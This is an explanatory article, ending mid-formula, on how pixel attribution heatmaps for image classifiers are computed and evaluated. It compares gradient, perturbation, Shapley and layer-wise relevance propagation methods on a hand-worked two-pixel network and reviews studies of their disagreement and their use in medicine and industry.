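# Pixel attribution heatmaps: how they are made, how they are tested, and whether they show what an image model uses

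## What a pixel heatmap claims about a model

A pixel attribution heatmap is a coloured overlay on an image that shows which parts of the image mattered to a model's output. When an image-recognition model labels a photograph "dog", for example, an attribution method gives every pixel a score for its part in that answer. In a common colour scheme, red marks pixels that counted towards the answer, blue marks pixels that counted against it, and pale areas made little difference. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods over the past decade, and the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations put the features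 in the same order.

### From pixels to a class score

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a greyscale image, each pixel holds one number, with 0 for black and higher numbers for brighter shades. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. An image classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns a class score for each class, such as "dog" or "cat". The class with the highest score is the model's answer. A last step usually turns the scores into probabilities. Heatmaps mostly explain the score before that step, because the probability of "dog" also changes whenever the score for "cat" does.

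The classifiers in this literature are nearly all neural networks, which compute their scores in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds up the products (often with a constant, the bias) and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A very common rule, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without a rule of this kind, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. With ReLU, different units output zero for different images, so a pixel can matter in one photograph and not in another.

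A training algorithm runs through labelled images and adjusts the weights little by little until the right class tends to get the highest score. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four networks to sort defects on silicon wafers, and even the smallest has 5.4 million of these adjustable numbers.

The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes very slightly and everything else stays the same. If the gradient is 2, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. If the gradient is 0, a tiny change to the pixel has almost no effect on the score.

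A heatmap applies to one output for one image. The same photograph has separate maps for "dog" and "cat", and neither describes how the model treats any other picture.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take an image with only two pixels, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, and a network with two hidden units ("hidden" because they sit between the pixels and the score):

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = ReLU(3) = 3
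- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) = ReLU(1) = 1
- f = h1 − h2 = 2

Every weight is 1 or −1 and there are no biases. For this input both sums are positive, so the ReLUs don't change them and the score simplifies to f = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2. Raising x1 by 0.1 raises both hidden units by 0.1, and the subtraction cancels the two increases. The gradient is therefore 0 for x1 and 2 for x2.

That formula holds only while x1 is at least as large as x2. Once x1 falls below x2, the difference x1 − x2 is negative, h2 stays at zero, and the score becomes x1 + x2 (for pixels that are not negative). A few inputs show the change:

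| Input | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| x1 slightly brighter | 2.1 | 1 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| x2 slightly brighter | 2 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| x1 turned grey | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 turned black | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 turned black | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Four meanings of "use"

People read a heatmap as showing what the model uses, but "uses" can mean several things. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate these meanings by asking, for each sense of "important", when a feature would have no importance. Four senses matter for heatmaps.

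*Local sensitivity* is whether a small change to the pixel would change the score, which is what the gradient measures. A small change to x1 would not change the score, but x1 still matters to the network because it affects the score once it drops below 1. Real networks can also use pixels to which they are not locally sensitive. Raskutti and colleagues computed gradient maps for ten handwritten zeros from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. They used the five to which a small network gave the highest probability of being a zero and the five to which it gave the lowest. The network had certainly used the pixels to recognise the zeros it got right, but the maps for those zeros were almost blank because the output had levelled off and small changes to the pixels hardly affected it.

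*Contribution* is the pixel's share of the score, measured from a baseline, which is an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black or blurred image. Most methods of this kind aim for shares that add up exactly to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline, a property called completeness or conservation. With an all-black baseline, the two-pixel network has 2 points to divide. With (0, 1) as the baseline, only x1 differs from the image, so x1 gets the whole difference in score, which is 1. With (2, 0), x2 gets the full 2. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example, the function x1 × x2 at the point (1, 1), where a standard method splits the credit equally with one baseline and gives it all to x2 with another. They regard both answers as valid because each baseline sets up a different comparison.

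A model shows *reliance* on a pixel if removing that pixel would change the output. Turning x1 black lowers the score from 2 to 1, and turning x2 black instead lowers it from 2 to 0. These drops of 1 and 2 add up to 3, which is more than the original score, so they can't be read as shares of it. The effect of removing a pixel also depends on what replaces it. Replacing x1 with grey (a value of 1) leaves the score at 2.

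Reliance can also be measured over a whole dataset. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines it as the model's error after a feature's values are scrambled, divided by its ordinary error. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance. This tests a fixed model. Training a new model without the feature is a different test and can give a different answer, because the new model may get the same information from other features.

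*Informativeness* is whether the pixel is related to the label in the data. Sensitivity, contribution and reliance are facts about the model, and the table above is enough to work them out once someone has fixed the baseline and the rule for sharing. Informativeness depends on the images and their labels, so you can't find it from the weights of the two-pixel network. Raskutti and colleagues describe a pair of features that always have the same value, which is also the value to predict. A model that reads only one of them is always right, so it can ignore the other even though that feature is perfectly informative. A model may also need a pixel that is unrelated to the label. In an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), subtracting a pure-noise feature from a noisy one recovers the signal.

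Researchers disagree about this last case. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out that the field commonly assumes that highlighted features carry information about the label, and they cite a proposal to call a feature important only if it has such a statistical link. That condition makes sense for someone choosing which features to follow up in a scientific experiment. But when a model works by cancelling noise, a map that meets the condition cannot also show everything the model computes with, because it leaves out the noise feature, which the model uses.

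None of the four meanings is about causes in the outside world. A bright patch on a chest X-ray heatmap does not mean that the tissue there caused the disease. Sarpong and Commey call this confusion a major source of misreading in high-stakes settings.

The number a heatmap should give x1 depends on what the heatmap is meant to measure. The score's sensitivity to x1 is 0. Removing x1 lowers the score by 1 point or leaves it unchanged, depending on what replaces it. The image scores 2 points more than a black image, and x1's share of that difference depends on the rule used to divide it.

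### Faithful maps and convincing maps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, defines two terms that are also needed to discuss heatmaps. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

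With images, plausibility is easy to measure and tempting to rely on. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes scores that count how many of the pixels a heatmap marks as important fall inside an outline a person has drawn around the object. If the object is a dog, the score is high when the heatmap covers the dog, even if the model used the grass to decide.

Disagreement between a person and a map is just as hard to interpret. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers who interpret X-rays disagreed with the model's heatmap 45.8% of the time and agreed with it perfectly 22.2% of the time. If a radiographer objects that a map highlights an empty corner of the film, the model may really depend on that corner, which would be a serious fault, or it may depend on the bone and the map is wrong. Agreement doesn't settle the question either, because a method can trace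 the prominent shapes in a picture while reflecting little of the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that a plain edge detector produces images strikingly similar to some maps, and warned against judging maps by eye.

Anyone can check a classifier's answer against the image's label, but there is no answer key for a heatmap. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, says checking explanations is difficult because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. This is true in practice for both language and image models, but it may not be the whole difficulty. Every weight and intermediate number in a network can be inspected. In the two-pixel network, a reader can easily see all of them, yet the right score for x1 is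 still unsettled. Part of the difficulty is the size of most networks, and part is that "how much did this pixel matter?" has no single answer until someone specifies what "matter" means. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct "usually ill-posed".

Some maps are better than others, because a map can be false once its meaning is fixed. For example, a map that gives x1 a local sensitivity of 2 is wrong, even if it looks sensible.

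### Who relies on the maps

Doctors are the most closely studied users. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models, 37 of which used attribution methods. Clinicians tend to rate the maps well, but the more rigorous studies found little benefit to diagnosis. In one, the model's prediction alone raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant. When the explanations led surgeons to change their decisions, 31% of the changes were for the worse or otherwise incorrect. In a separate experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions from the AI. The experimenters had designed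 those maps by hand, so the failure was not due to an unfaithful attribution method. The radiologists did not use the maps to catch errors. If so, doctors are unlikely to question a map that wrongly shows the model relying on a believable piece of anatomy, which puts patients at risk.

Factories use heatmaps to help people and models inspect products together. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that, in an inspection task designed with Siemens, workers who saw a model's quality score with a heatmap did better than workers who saw only the score. Engineers who approve a classifier need to know whether the heatmap shows why the model gave its score, and a map can help a worker find a scratch without showing that. Jia and colleagues want maps to help engineers verify that a classifier responds to real evidence of a defect and not to a spurious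 spatial pattern. They find that industrial papers overwhelmingly display heatmaps without checking that the highlighted pixels drive the prediction. Without that check, engineers could approve a classifier that has learned where on a wafer defects usually occur, rather than what they look like, and it could then miss defects in new places.

Developers and auditors use heatmaps to look for shortcuts, rules that work on the training images by accident. Clark and colleagues mention medical models that rely on chest tubes or radiographic markers instead of signs of disease. In the best-known case, heatmaps revealed that a model was recognizing pictures of horses by a photographer's watermark. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, consider attribution useful for triage, debugging and a first round of auditing,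 but insufficient by itself to explain a model's internal computation. An inaccurate map can let a faulty model into use by missing a shortcut, or lead developers to repair sound data by showing a shortcut that doesn't exist.

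## Heatmaps from gradients and from hiding pixels

Most attribution methods score pixels in one of two ways. Gradient methods work back through the network's layers to find how the class score responds to changes in each pixel. Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and record how the class score changes, without using the network's internals. A basic gradient map needs one forward pass, which runs the image through the network to get its class scores, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients of one score for all the pixels at once, however large the image. A perturbation map needs a new forward pass for every altered copy of the image.

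### The plain gradient and gradient times input

The simplest heatmap shows the gradient itself:

score of pixel i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures local sensitivity. A colour pixel has three gradients, one per colour channel. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the original version of the method drops their signs and keeps the largest, so the map shows where the score is sensitive but not in which direction. For the two-pixel network, the gradient map is (0, 2).

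*Gradient times input* multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value:

score of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The product estimates how much the score would drop if the pixel faded to black, assuming the gradient stayed the same. It turns sensitivity into a rough measure of contribution and still takes only one forward and one backward pass. In the two-pixel network, the product is 2 × 0 = 0 for x1 and 1 × 2 = 2 for x2. These add up to the score of 2. The products always add up to the score in a ReLU network without biases, because doubling every pixel doubles the score. Sarpong and Commey limit this property to linear functions, which is too strict. With biases, the products usually don't add up to the score.

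### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is a single pixel, climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0, even though this pixel is the only input and has raised the score from 0 to 1. Researchers call this levelling-off *saturation*, and it also explains the nearly blank digit maps of Raskutti and colleagues.

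Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced *Integrated Gradients* in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method collects gradients along the whole way from a baseline b to the image x:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

In practice, a program computes the gradient at a series of blends from the baseline (α = 0) to the image (α = 1). It then averages each pixel's gradients and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. In the one-pixel example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5 and the pixel changes by 2, so the score is 1, which is the full rise in the output.

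Every blend requires a forward and a backward pass. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites the inventors' finding that 20 to 300 blends bring the result within 5% of the exact integral.

The pixel scores satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to f(x) − f(b). At each small step along the path, the change in f is the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the change in that pixel. A pixel's score is its total contribution over all the steps, so together the scores equal the total change in f.

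On the two-pixel network, the path from black runs through the points (2α, α). Since x1 is larger than x2 along this path, the gradient stays at (0, 2) and Integrated Gradients gives (0, 2), the same as gradient times input. The two methods agree on every ReLU network without biases when the baseline is black, because dimming the whole image evenly doesn't switch any unit on or off.

Other paths between the same two points would divide the score differently. If x2 rises first and x1 second, each adds 1. If x1 rises first, it adds nothing and x2 adds 2. The inventors defended the straight line with axioms, properties that any good method should have. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim of uniqueness. They supply four sets of axioms that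 each single out the method within a class of attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey reply that each of these proofs fixes the class and the path in advance. The axioms are a reason to prefer the straight line to another path, but they don't tell us what happens when a pixel disappears.

### Choosing the baseline

Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − bᵢ, the difference between a pixel's value and its baseline value, so a pixel that matches the baseline scores 0. With a black baseline, the black pixels in a photo of a black cat score 0 even if the model uses them to recognise the cat. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, credit this warning to Sturmfels and colleagues, who argued that a baseline should represent missing information and that black often doesn't.

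On the two-pixel network, changing the baseline from black to an even grey of (1, 1) makes every value in the map zero. The grey image scores 2, the same as the input, so there is no difference in score to divide between the pixels.

Common alternatives to a black baseline include a heavily blurred copy of the image, the average of the training images, and a random sample of training images whose maps are then averaged. None is neutral. For example, the average image in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, is a uniform grey unlike any real photograph. Sarpong and Commey also point out that a straight path from black to the image passes through blends unlike the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. Schlegel and Hänsch describe work on climate models by Mamalakis and colleagues, who recommend choosing the baseline to suit the scientific question.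 This is sensible, but it means that a map published without its baseline is incomplete.

### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. To reduce the speckle, Smilkov and colleagues proposed in *SmoothGrad* (2017) to average the gradient maps of n copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

score of pixel i = (1/n) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + noiseₖ)

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives the usual noise level as 10–20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values. A typical run uses fifty noisy copies, which require fifty forward and fifty backward passes.

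The result is the average sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the image. On the two-pixel network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 leaves the map at almost exactly (0, 2). Noise with a standard deviation of 1, far above the usual level, sometimes pushes x1 below x2, where both pixels have a gradient of 1, and the average becomes about (0.22, 1.74).

Sarpong and Commey show that this average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. Some programs drop the gradients' signs before averaging, so the resulting map is not the gradient of any smoothed model. *SmoothGrad* also applies the averaging to Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and reports more visually coherent maps for both. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but they may not be more faithful to the model.

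### Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM

*Guided Backpropagation*, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes the backward pass itself. An ordinary backward pass sends a signal down through a ReLU unit only if the unit was on (above zero) in the forward pass. The guided version also blocks negative signals, a rule that *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) spells out:

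signal sent down = signal received, if the unit was on and the signal is positive; otherwise 0

In the two-pixel network, h1 receives a signal of 1 and h2 a signal of −1. The ordinary pass keeps both, and they cancel at x1. The guided pass blocks the −1, so only h1's signal is left, and both pixels get 1. The method still takes one forward and one backward pass.

It is hard to say what (1, 1) measures. A small change to x1 doesn't affect the score, and turning x2 black lowers it by 2 points. The map traces the connections that support the score and leaves out whatever opposes it. Wang and colleagues consider this omission of negative influence a clear drawback, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps hardly change when the network's weights are random.

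*Grad-CAM*, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), stops before it reaches the pixels. It was designed for convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image. Each detector in a layer produces a grid of activations, its feature map Aₖ. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer, averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight wₖ, and combines the grids:

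map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ), with wₖ = the average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over the grid

A program then enlarges the small result to the size of the image. The map shows where the last convolutional layer detected patterns that favour the class. Computing it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its scores don't sum to any particular quantity.

The grid is coarse. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reduces a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels to a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. The two-pixel network is an extreme case. It amounts to a convolution with two detectors and a single position, so one cell covers the whole image. The weighted sum for that cell is 1 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 2, so both pixels get 2.

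Aksoy's *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions and measured the overlap between each map and the lesion's outline. Grad-CAM's overlap rose from 0.046 on small lesions to 0.171 on large ones, the steepest rise of the seven. Grad-CAM's coarse cells are a likely reason, but probably not the only one, because the overlap also more than doubled for three other methods.

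### Occlusion, RISE and LIME

*Occlusion* measures reliance directly. In the original version, by Zeiler and Fergus, a grey square moves across the image and the program records the drop in the class score at each position:

score of a patch = f(x) − f(x with the patch replaced)

Each patch position requires one forward pass. With single pixels as patches and black as the replacement, the heatmap for the two-pixel network is (1, 2). Because the method hides only one patch at a time, it can miss evidence that appears twice in the image. If either of two wheels is enough for the answer "car", hiding one doesn't change the output, so both score 0.

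Schlegel and Hänsch tested how much the settings matter for a network that maps floods in satellite radar images of 512 × 512 pixels. They varied the patch size from 8 × 8 to 128 × 128 pixels, which requires 4,096 and 16 passes respectively if the patches don't overlap. Larger patches produced larger scores and combined river and bank in one score. They also tried five kinds of replacement, including the image's lowest value, a patch from another image and the patch's own pixels in random order. Some of the maps contradicted each other. Water looks dark on radar, so filling a patch with the lowest value in effect paints water there, and the network responds to this new evidence as well as to the missing evidence.

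*RISE* hides many random parts at once. Petsiuk and colleagues, in *RISE* (2018), make each mask by switching off random cells of a small grid, enlarging the grid to the size of the image and shifting it a little. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains, a pixel's score is in essence the model's average output over the masked images that leave the pixel visible:

score of pixel i = average of f(masked image), over the masks that keep pixel i

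RISE needs a forward pass for each mask, and a smooth map usually takes thousands of masks. If each of the two pixels is visible half the time, the score for x1 is the average of f(2, 0) = 0 and f(2, 1) = 2, which is 1. The score for x2 is the average of f(0, 1) = 1 and f(2, 1) = 2, which is 1.5. A pixel with no effect on the output would score 0.75, the average over all masks, rather than 0, so only the differences between RISE scores are informative.

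*LIME* also hides random parts of the image, usually superpixels, which are patches that follow the image's contours. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the score based on which superpixels are visible, and the weights become the heatmap. Aksoy used 1,000 altered copies of each image.

Masking can be slow. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports that one masking method takes several hours to run on a single image across 60 variants.

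### Shapley values

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. For a heatmap, the players are pixels or patches, and v(S) is the score when only the set S is visible. Reveal the pixels one at a time in a random order and note how much the score changes when pixel i appears. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders:

score of pixel i = average over orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)], where S is the set of pixels revealed before i

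With two pixels there are two orders. If x1 comes first, it adds f(2, 0) − f(0, 0) = 0, and x2 then adds 2. If x2 comes first, it adds 1, and x1 then adds 1. The averages are 0.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2, and they add up to 2.

The exact calculation needs the score of every possible set of pixels, which means 4 sets for two pixels and more than a million for twenty. Programs therefore group pixels into superpixels and take samples. One approach averages over a limited number of random orders. *KernelSHAP* scores random sets and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the weighting chosen so that using all the sets would give the exact Shapley values. *GradientSHAP* averages gradients at random points between the image and random baselines, so it is closely related to Integrated Gradients. People often call all of these methods "SHAP".

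Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy a short list of fairness axioms, but the axioms don't define v(S) for an image with missing pixels. A program can fill the gaps with fixed values or with values that are likely given the visible pixels. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels never are.

### The methods side by side

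| Method | What it measures | Passes through the network | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Sensitivity at this image | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad (noise of 1) | Average sensitivity nearby | About 50 of each | 0.22 | 1.74 |
| Gradient times input | Rough contribution | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients from black | Contribution along a straight path | 20–300 of each | 0 | 2 |
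| Shapley values, black fill | Contribution averaged over orders | One forward per set, often thousands | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Occlusion to black | Reliance, one patch at a time | One forward per patch | 1 | 2 |
| RISE, black fill | Average output with the pixel visible | One forward per mask, often thousands | 1 | 1.5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Supporting connections only | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 | 1 |
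| Grad-CAM | Location of supporting patterns | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | 2 | 2 |

The scores for x1 range from 0 to 2, and all of them are calculated correctly. The gradient measures the effect of a small change to x1, while occlusion measures the effect of removing it.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both measure contribution from a black baseline, but their results differ. Integrated Gradients follows a straight path that never enters the region where x1 is smaller than x2, but half of the Shapley orders enter it because they reveal x2 while x1 is still black. Basic layer-wise relevance propagation also gives (0, 2). No method in the table measures informativeness, since none uses the labels.

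### How far methods disagree on real images

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all of them said that the raw scores of different methods aren't comparable. They cared instead about whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

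Krishna and colleagues ran six methods on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with 1,449 photographs. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked the pixels almost independently, with a rank correlation of 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP, which score superpixels, reached 0.90. They suggest that the size of the scored units affects agreement. It may, but LIME and KernelSHAP are also closely related methods that hide the same superpixels, so the comparison can't show whether unit size or the similarity of the methods explains the higher correlation.

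The later paper *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods with sampled Shapley values over image segments, using 50 images and 64 random orders. On Swin-T, a recent type of image network, the rank correlation with the Shapley values was 0.52 for Grad-CAM, 0.31 for SmoothGrad, 0.21 for the plain gradient and 0.19 for Integrated Gradients. Scoring segments rather than pixels evidently doesn't make different kinds of method agree.

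Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different senses of "use". On tabular data about criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) found the same split in models that link brain scans to behaviour. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated at 0.96 or more, while the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients correlated at −0.35 in one model. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the input, which the plain gradient doesn't do. Their close agreement doesn't show that either is right, since both could be making the same mistake.

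On ordinary photographs, though, every pair of gradient methods that Krishna and colleagues tested disagreed strongly pixel by pixel. Noise is probably part of the reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria detection in blood smears, mapped where pairs of methods agreed and disagreed. Grad-CAM and a close variant agreed on the centre of the parasite and differed at its edge. For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, both the agreement and the disagreement looked like salt-and-pepper noise.

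In another malaria study, *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), the maps from Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP had an average overlap of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical regions, and a rank correlation of 0.52. LIME and SHAP reached only 0.48, far below the 0.90 that Krishna and colleagues found for LIME and KernelSHAP. For one detection, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact at the edge of the picture, LIME highlighted the parasite, and SHAP spread its scores over the image. A technician who saw only LIME's map would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The study proposes sending such cases to a person for review, which is reasonable even when nobody knows which map is right.

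Overlap figures also depend on the cut-off used to turn a graded map into a region, so figures from different studies are hard to compare. In Aksoy's comparison, XRAI, which sums Integrated Gradients scores over image regions, beat LIME 0.28 to 0.16 at a low cut-off but narrowly lost to it at a high one.

The choice of heatmap method can change a study's conclusion. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) tests a heatmap-based quality score for image generators. The score tracked human judgements closely when the heatmaps came from GradientSHAP or SmoothGrad, but generally not when they came from Grad-CAM or related methods. The exception was images of only 32 × 32 pixels, where coarse maps seem to do less harm.

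### Methods in current use

The 2025 and 2026 studies above repeatedly use Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients on convolutional networks, which is a rough guide to current practice. Grad-CAM may be popular more because it takes little compute and its smooth blobs are easy to read than because of any evidence that it is faithful to the model.

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and exchange information between them through attention, a set of computed weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others. *Attention rollout* builds a heatmap by combining these weights across layers. Nishankar and colleagues compared 14 existing methods on ten networks, eight of them transformers or hybrids. Gradient and perturbation methods, including SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, RISE and LIME, ran on all ten, but attention rollout worked only on the two with the original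 transformer design.

Grad-CAM produced a map for every network, but the maps were not always useful. Its highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 98% of images for ResNet-50 and in 55% for EfficientViT-B2, whose form of attention leaves no suitable final grid. The EfficientViT-B2 result is worse than picking a point at random, on a test considered easy in the paper because the objects are large and centred.

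For CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, newer methods search for the best set of patches to show the model. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a greedy search that repeatedly adds whichever region raises the score most. Ranking 64 regions this way takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 forward passes. Gu and colleagues report the best results so far on tests that insert and delete regions, but their search optimises much the same quantity those tests measure.

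## Layer-wise relevance propagation, rule by rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the pixels by passing it back through the network one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), for both neural networks and an older type of image classifier. The *relevance* of a pixel or hidden unit is the share of the score it receives. LRP is a family of methods, because the user has to choose a rule for splitting each unit's relevance among its inputs. Two rules can rank the same pixels in opposite orders.

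### Passing the score back

The calculation starts with an ordinary forward pass. Write aᵢ for the value of unit i, and wᵢⱼ for the weight that connects it to unit j in the next layer. Unit i then contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢ × wᵢⱼ to the sum at j. The output begins with relevance equal to the class score, and every unit j hands its relevance Rⱼ down in proportion to the contributions it received:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

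The fraction is i's share of the total input to j, and the outer sum adds up the relevance i gets from all the units it feeds. The shares at each unit add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This property, called conservation, means that the pixel relevances add up to the class score. People now call the basic propagation rule LRP-0.

On the two-pixel network, with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the steps are:

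- The output has relevance 2. It received 3 from h1 and −1 from h2, so h1 gets 3/2 × 2 = 3 and h2 gets −1/2 × 2 = −1.
- h1 received 2 from x1 and 1 from x2. Of its relevance of 3, x1 gets 2 and x2 gets 1.
- h2 received 2 from x1 and −1 from x2, which add up to 1. Of its relevance of −1, x1 gets 2 × −1 = −2 and x2 gets −1 × −1 = 1.

The totals are 0 for x1 and 2 for x2.

### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

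Gradient times input also gives (0, 2), and in a ReLU network without biases the two methods always agree. To see why, suppose that every unit j in some layer has relevance aⱼ × gⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient of the score with respect to that unit. This holds at the output, where the gradient is 1. If unit j is on, ReLU has left its sum unchanged, so Σₖ zₖⱼ = aⱼ. Dividing by this sum cancels the aⱼ in the relevance, and unit i receives aᵢ × wᵢⱼ × gⱼ from unit j. If unit j is off, its value is 0 and it passes on no relevance. Adding up over j gives aᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼ × gⱼ over the units that are on. By the chain rule, that sum is the gradient at i, so the same relation holds one layer further down, and so on to the pixels.

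Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, prove this for networks that also contain max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Their proof also covers biases by treating each one as an extra input, so the biases receive part of the score. On VGG-16, a much-studied convolutional network, they received 92% of it on average, and the pixels received the rest.

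LRP-0 also inherits the gradient's sudden jumps. If both pixels of the small network equal 1, h2 is off and the map is (1, 1). If x1 rises to 1.01, h2 switches on and the map becomes (0, 2), although the score is still 2. On VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the images. The score barely changed, but 176 of the 13.6 million ReLU units switched on or off and thousands of max-pooling units selected a different input. The LRP-0 map changed by 1.5%, while the maps from three other LRP rules changed by about 0.1% or less.

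### The other rules

The *epsilon rule* adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ ± ε) × Rⱼ

Without the constant, shares can become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 100 and −99, for example, sum to 1 and give shares of 100 and −99. The constant damps units like this most, because their sums are small. It also absorbs some relevance, so the map adds up to less than the score. With ε = 1, the two-pixel map is (0.33, 0.83), and 0.83 of the original 2 points is lost.

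The *gamma rule* gives positive connections more influence. It replaces each weight w with w + γ × w⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and 0 otherwise, and then splits relevance as before. At γ = 0 this is LRP-0. As γ grows, negative connections have less influence.

The *alpha-beta rule* handles the two kinds of contribution separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ + β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

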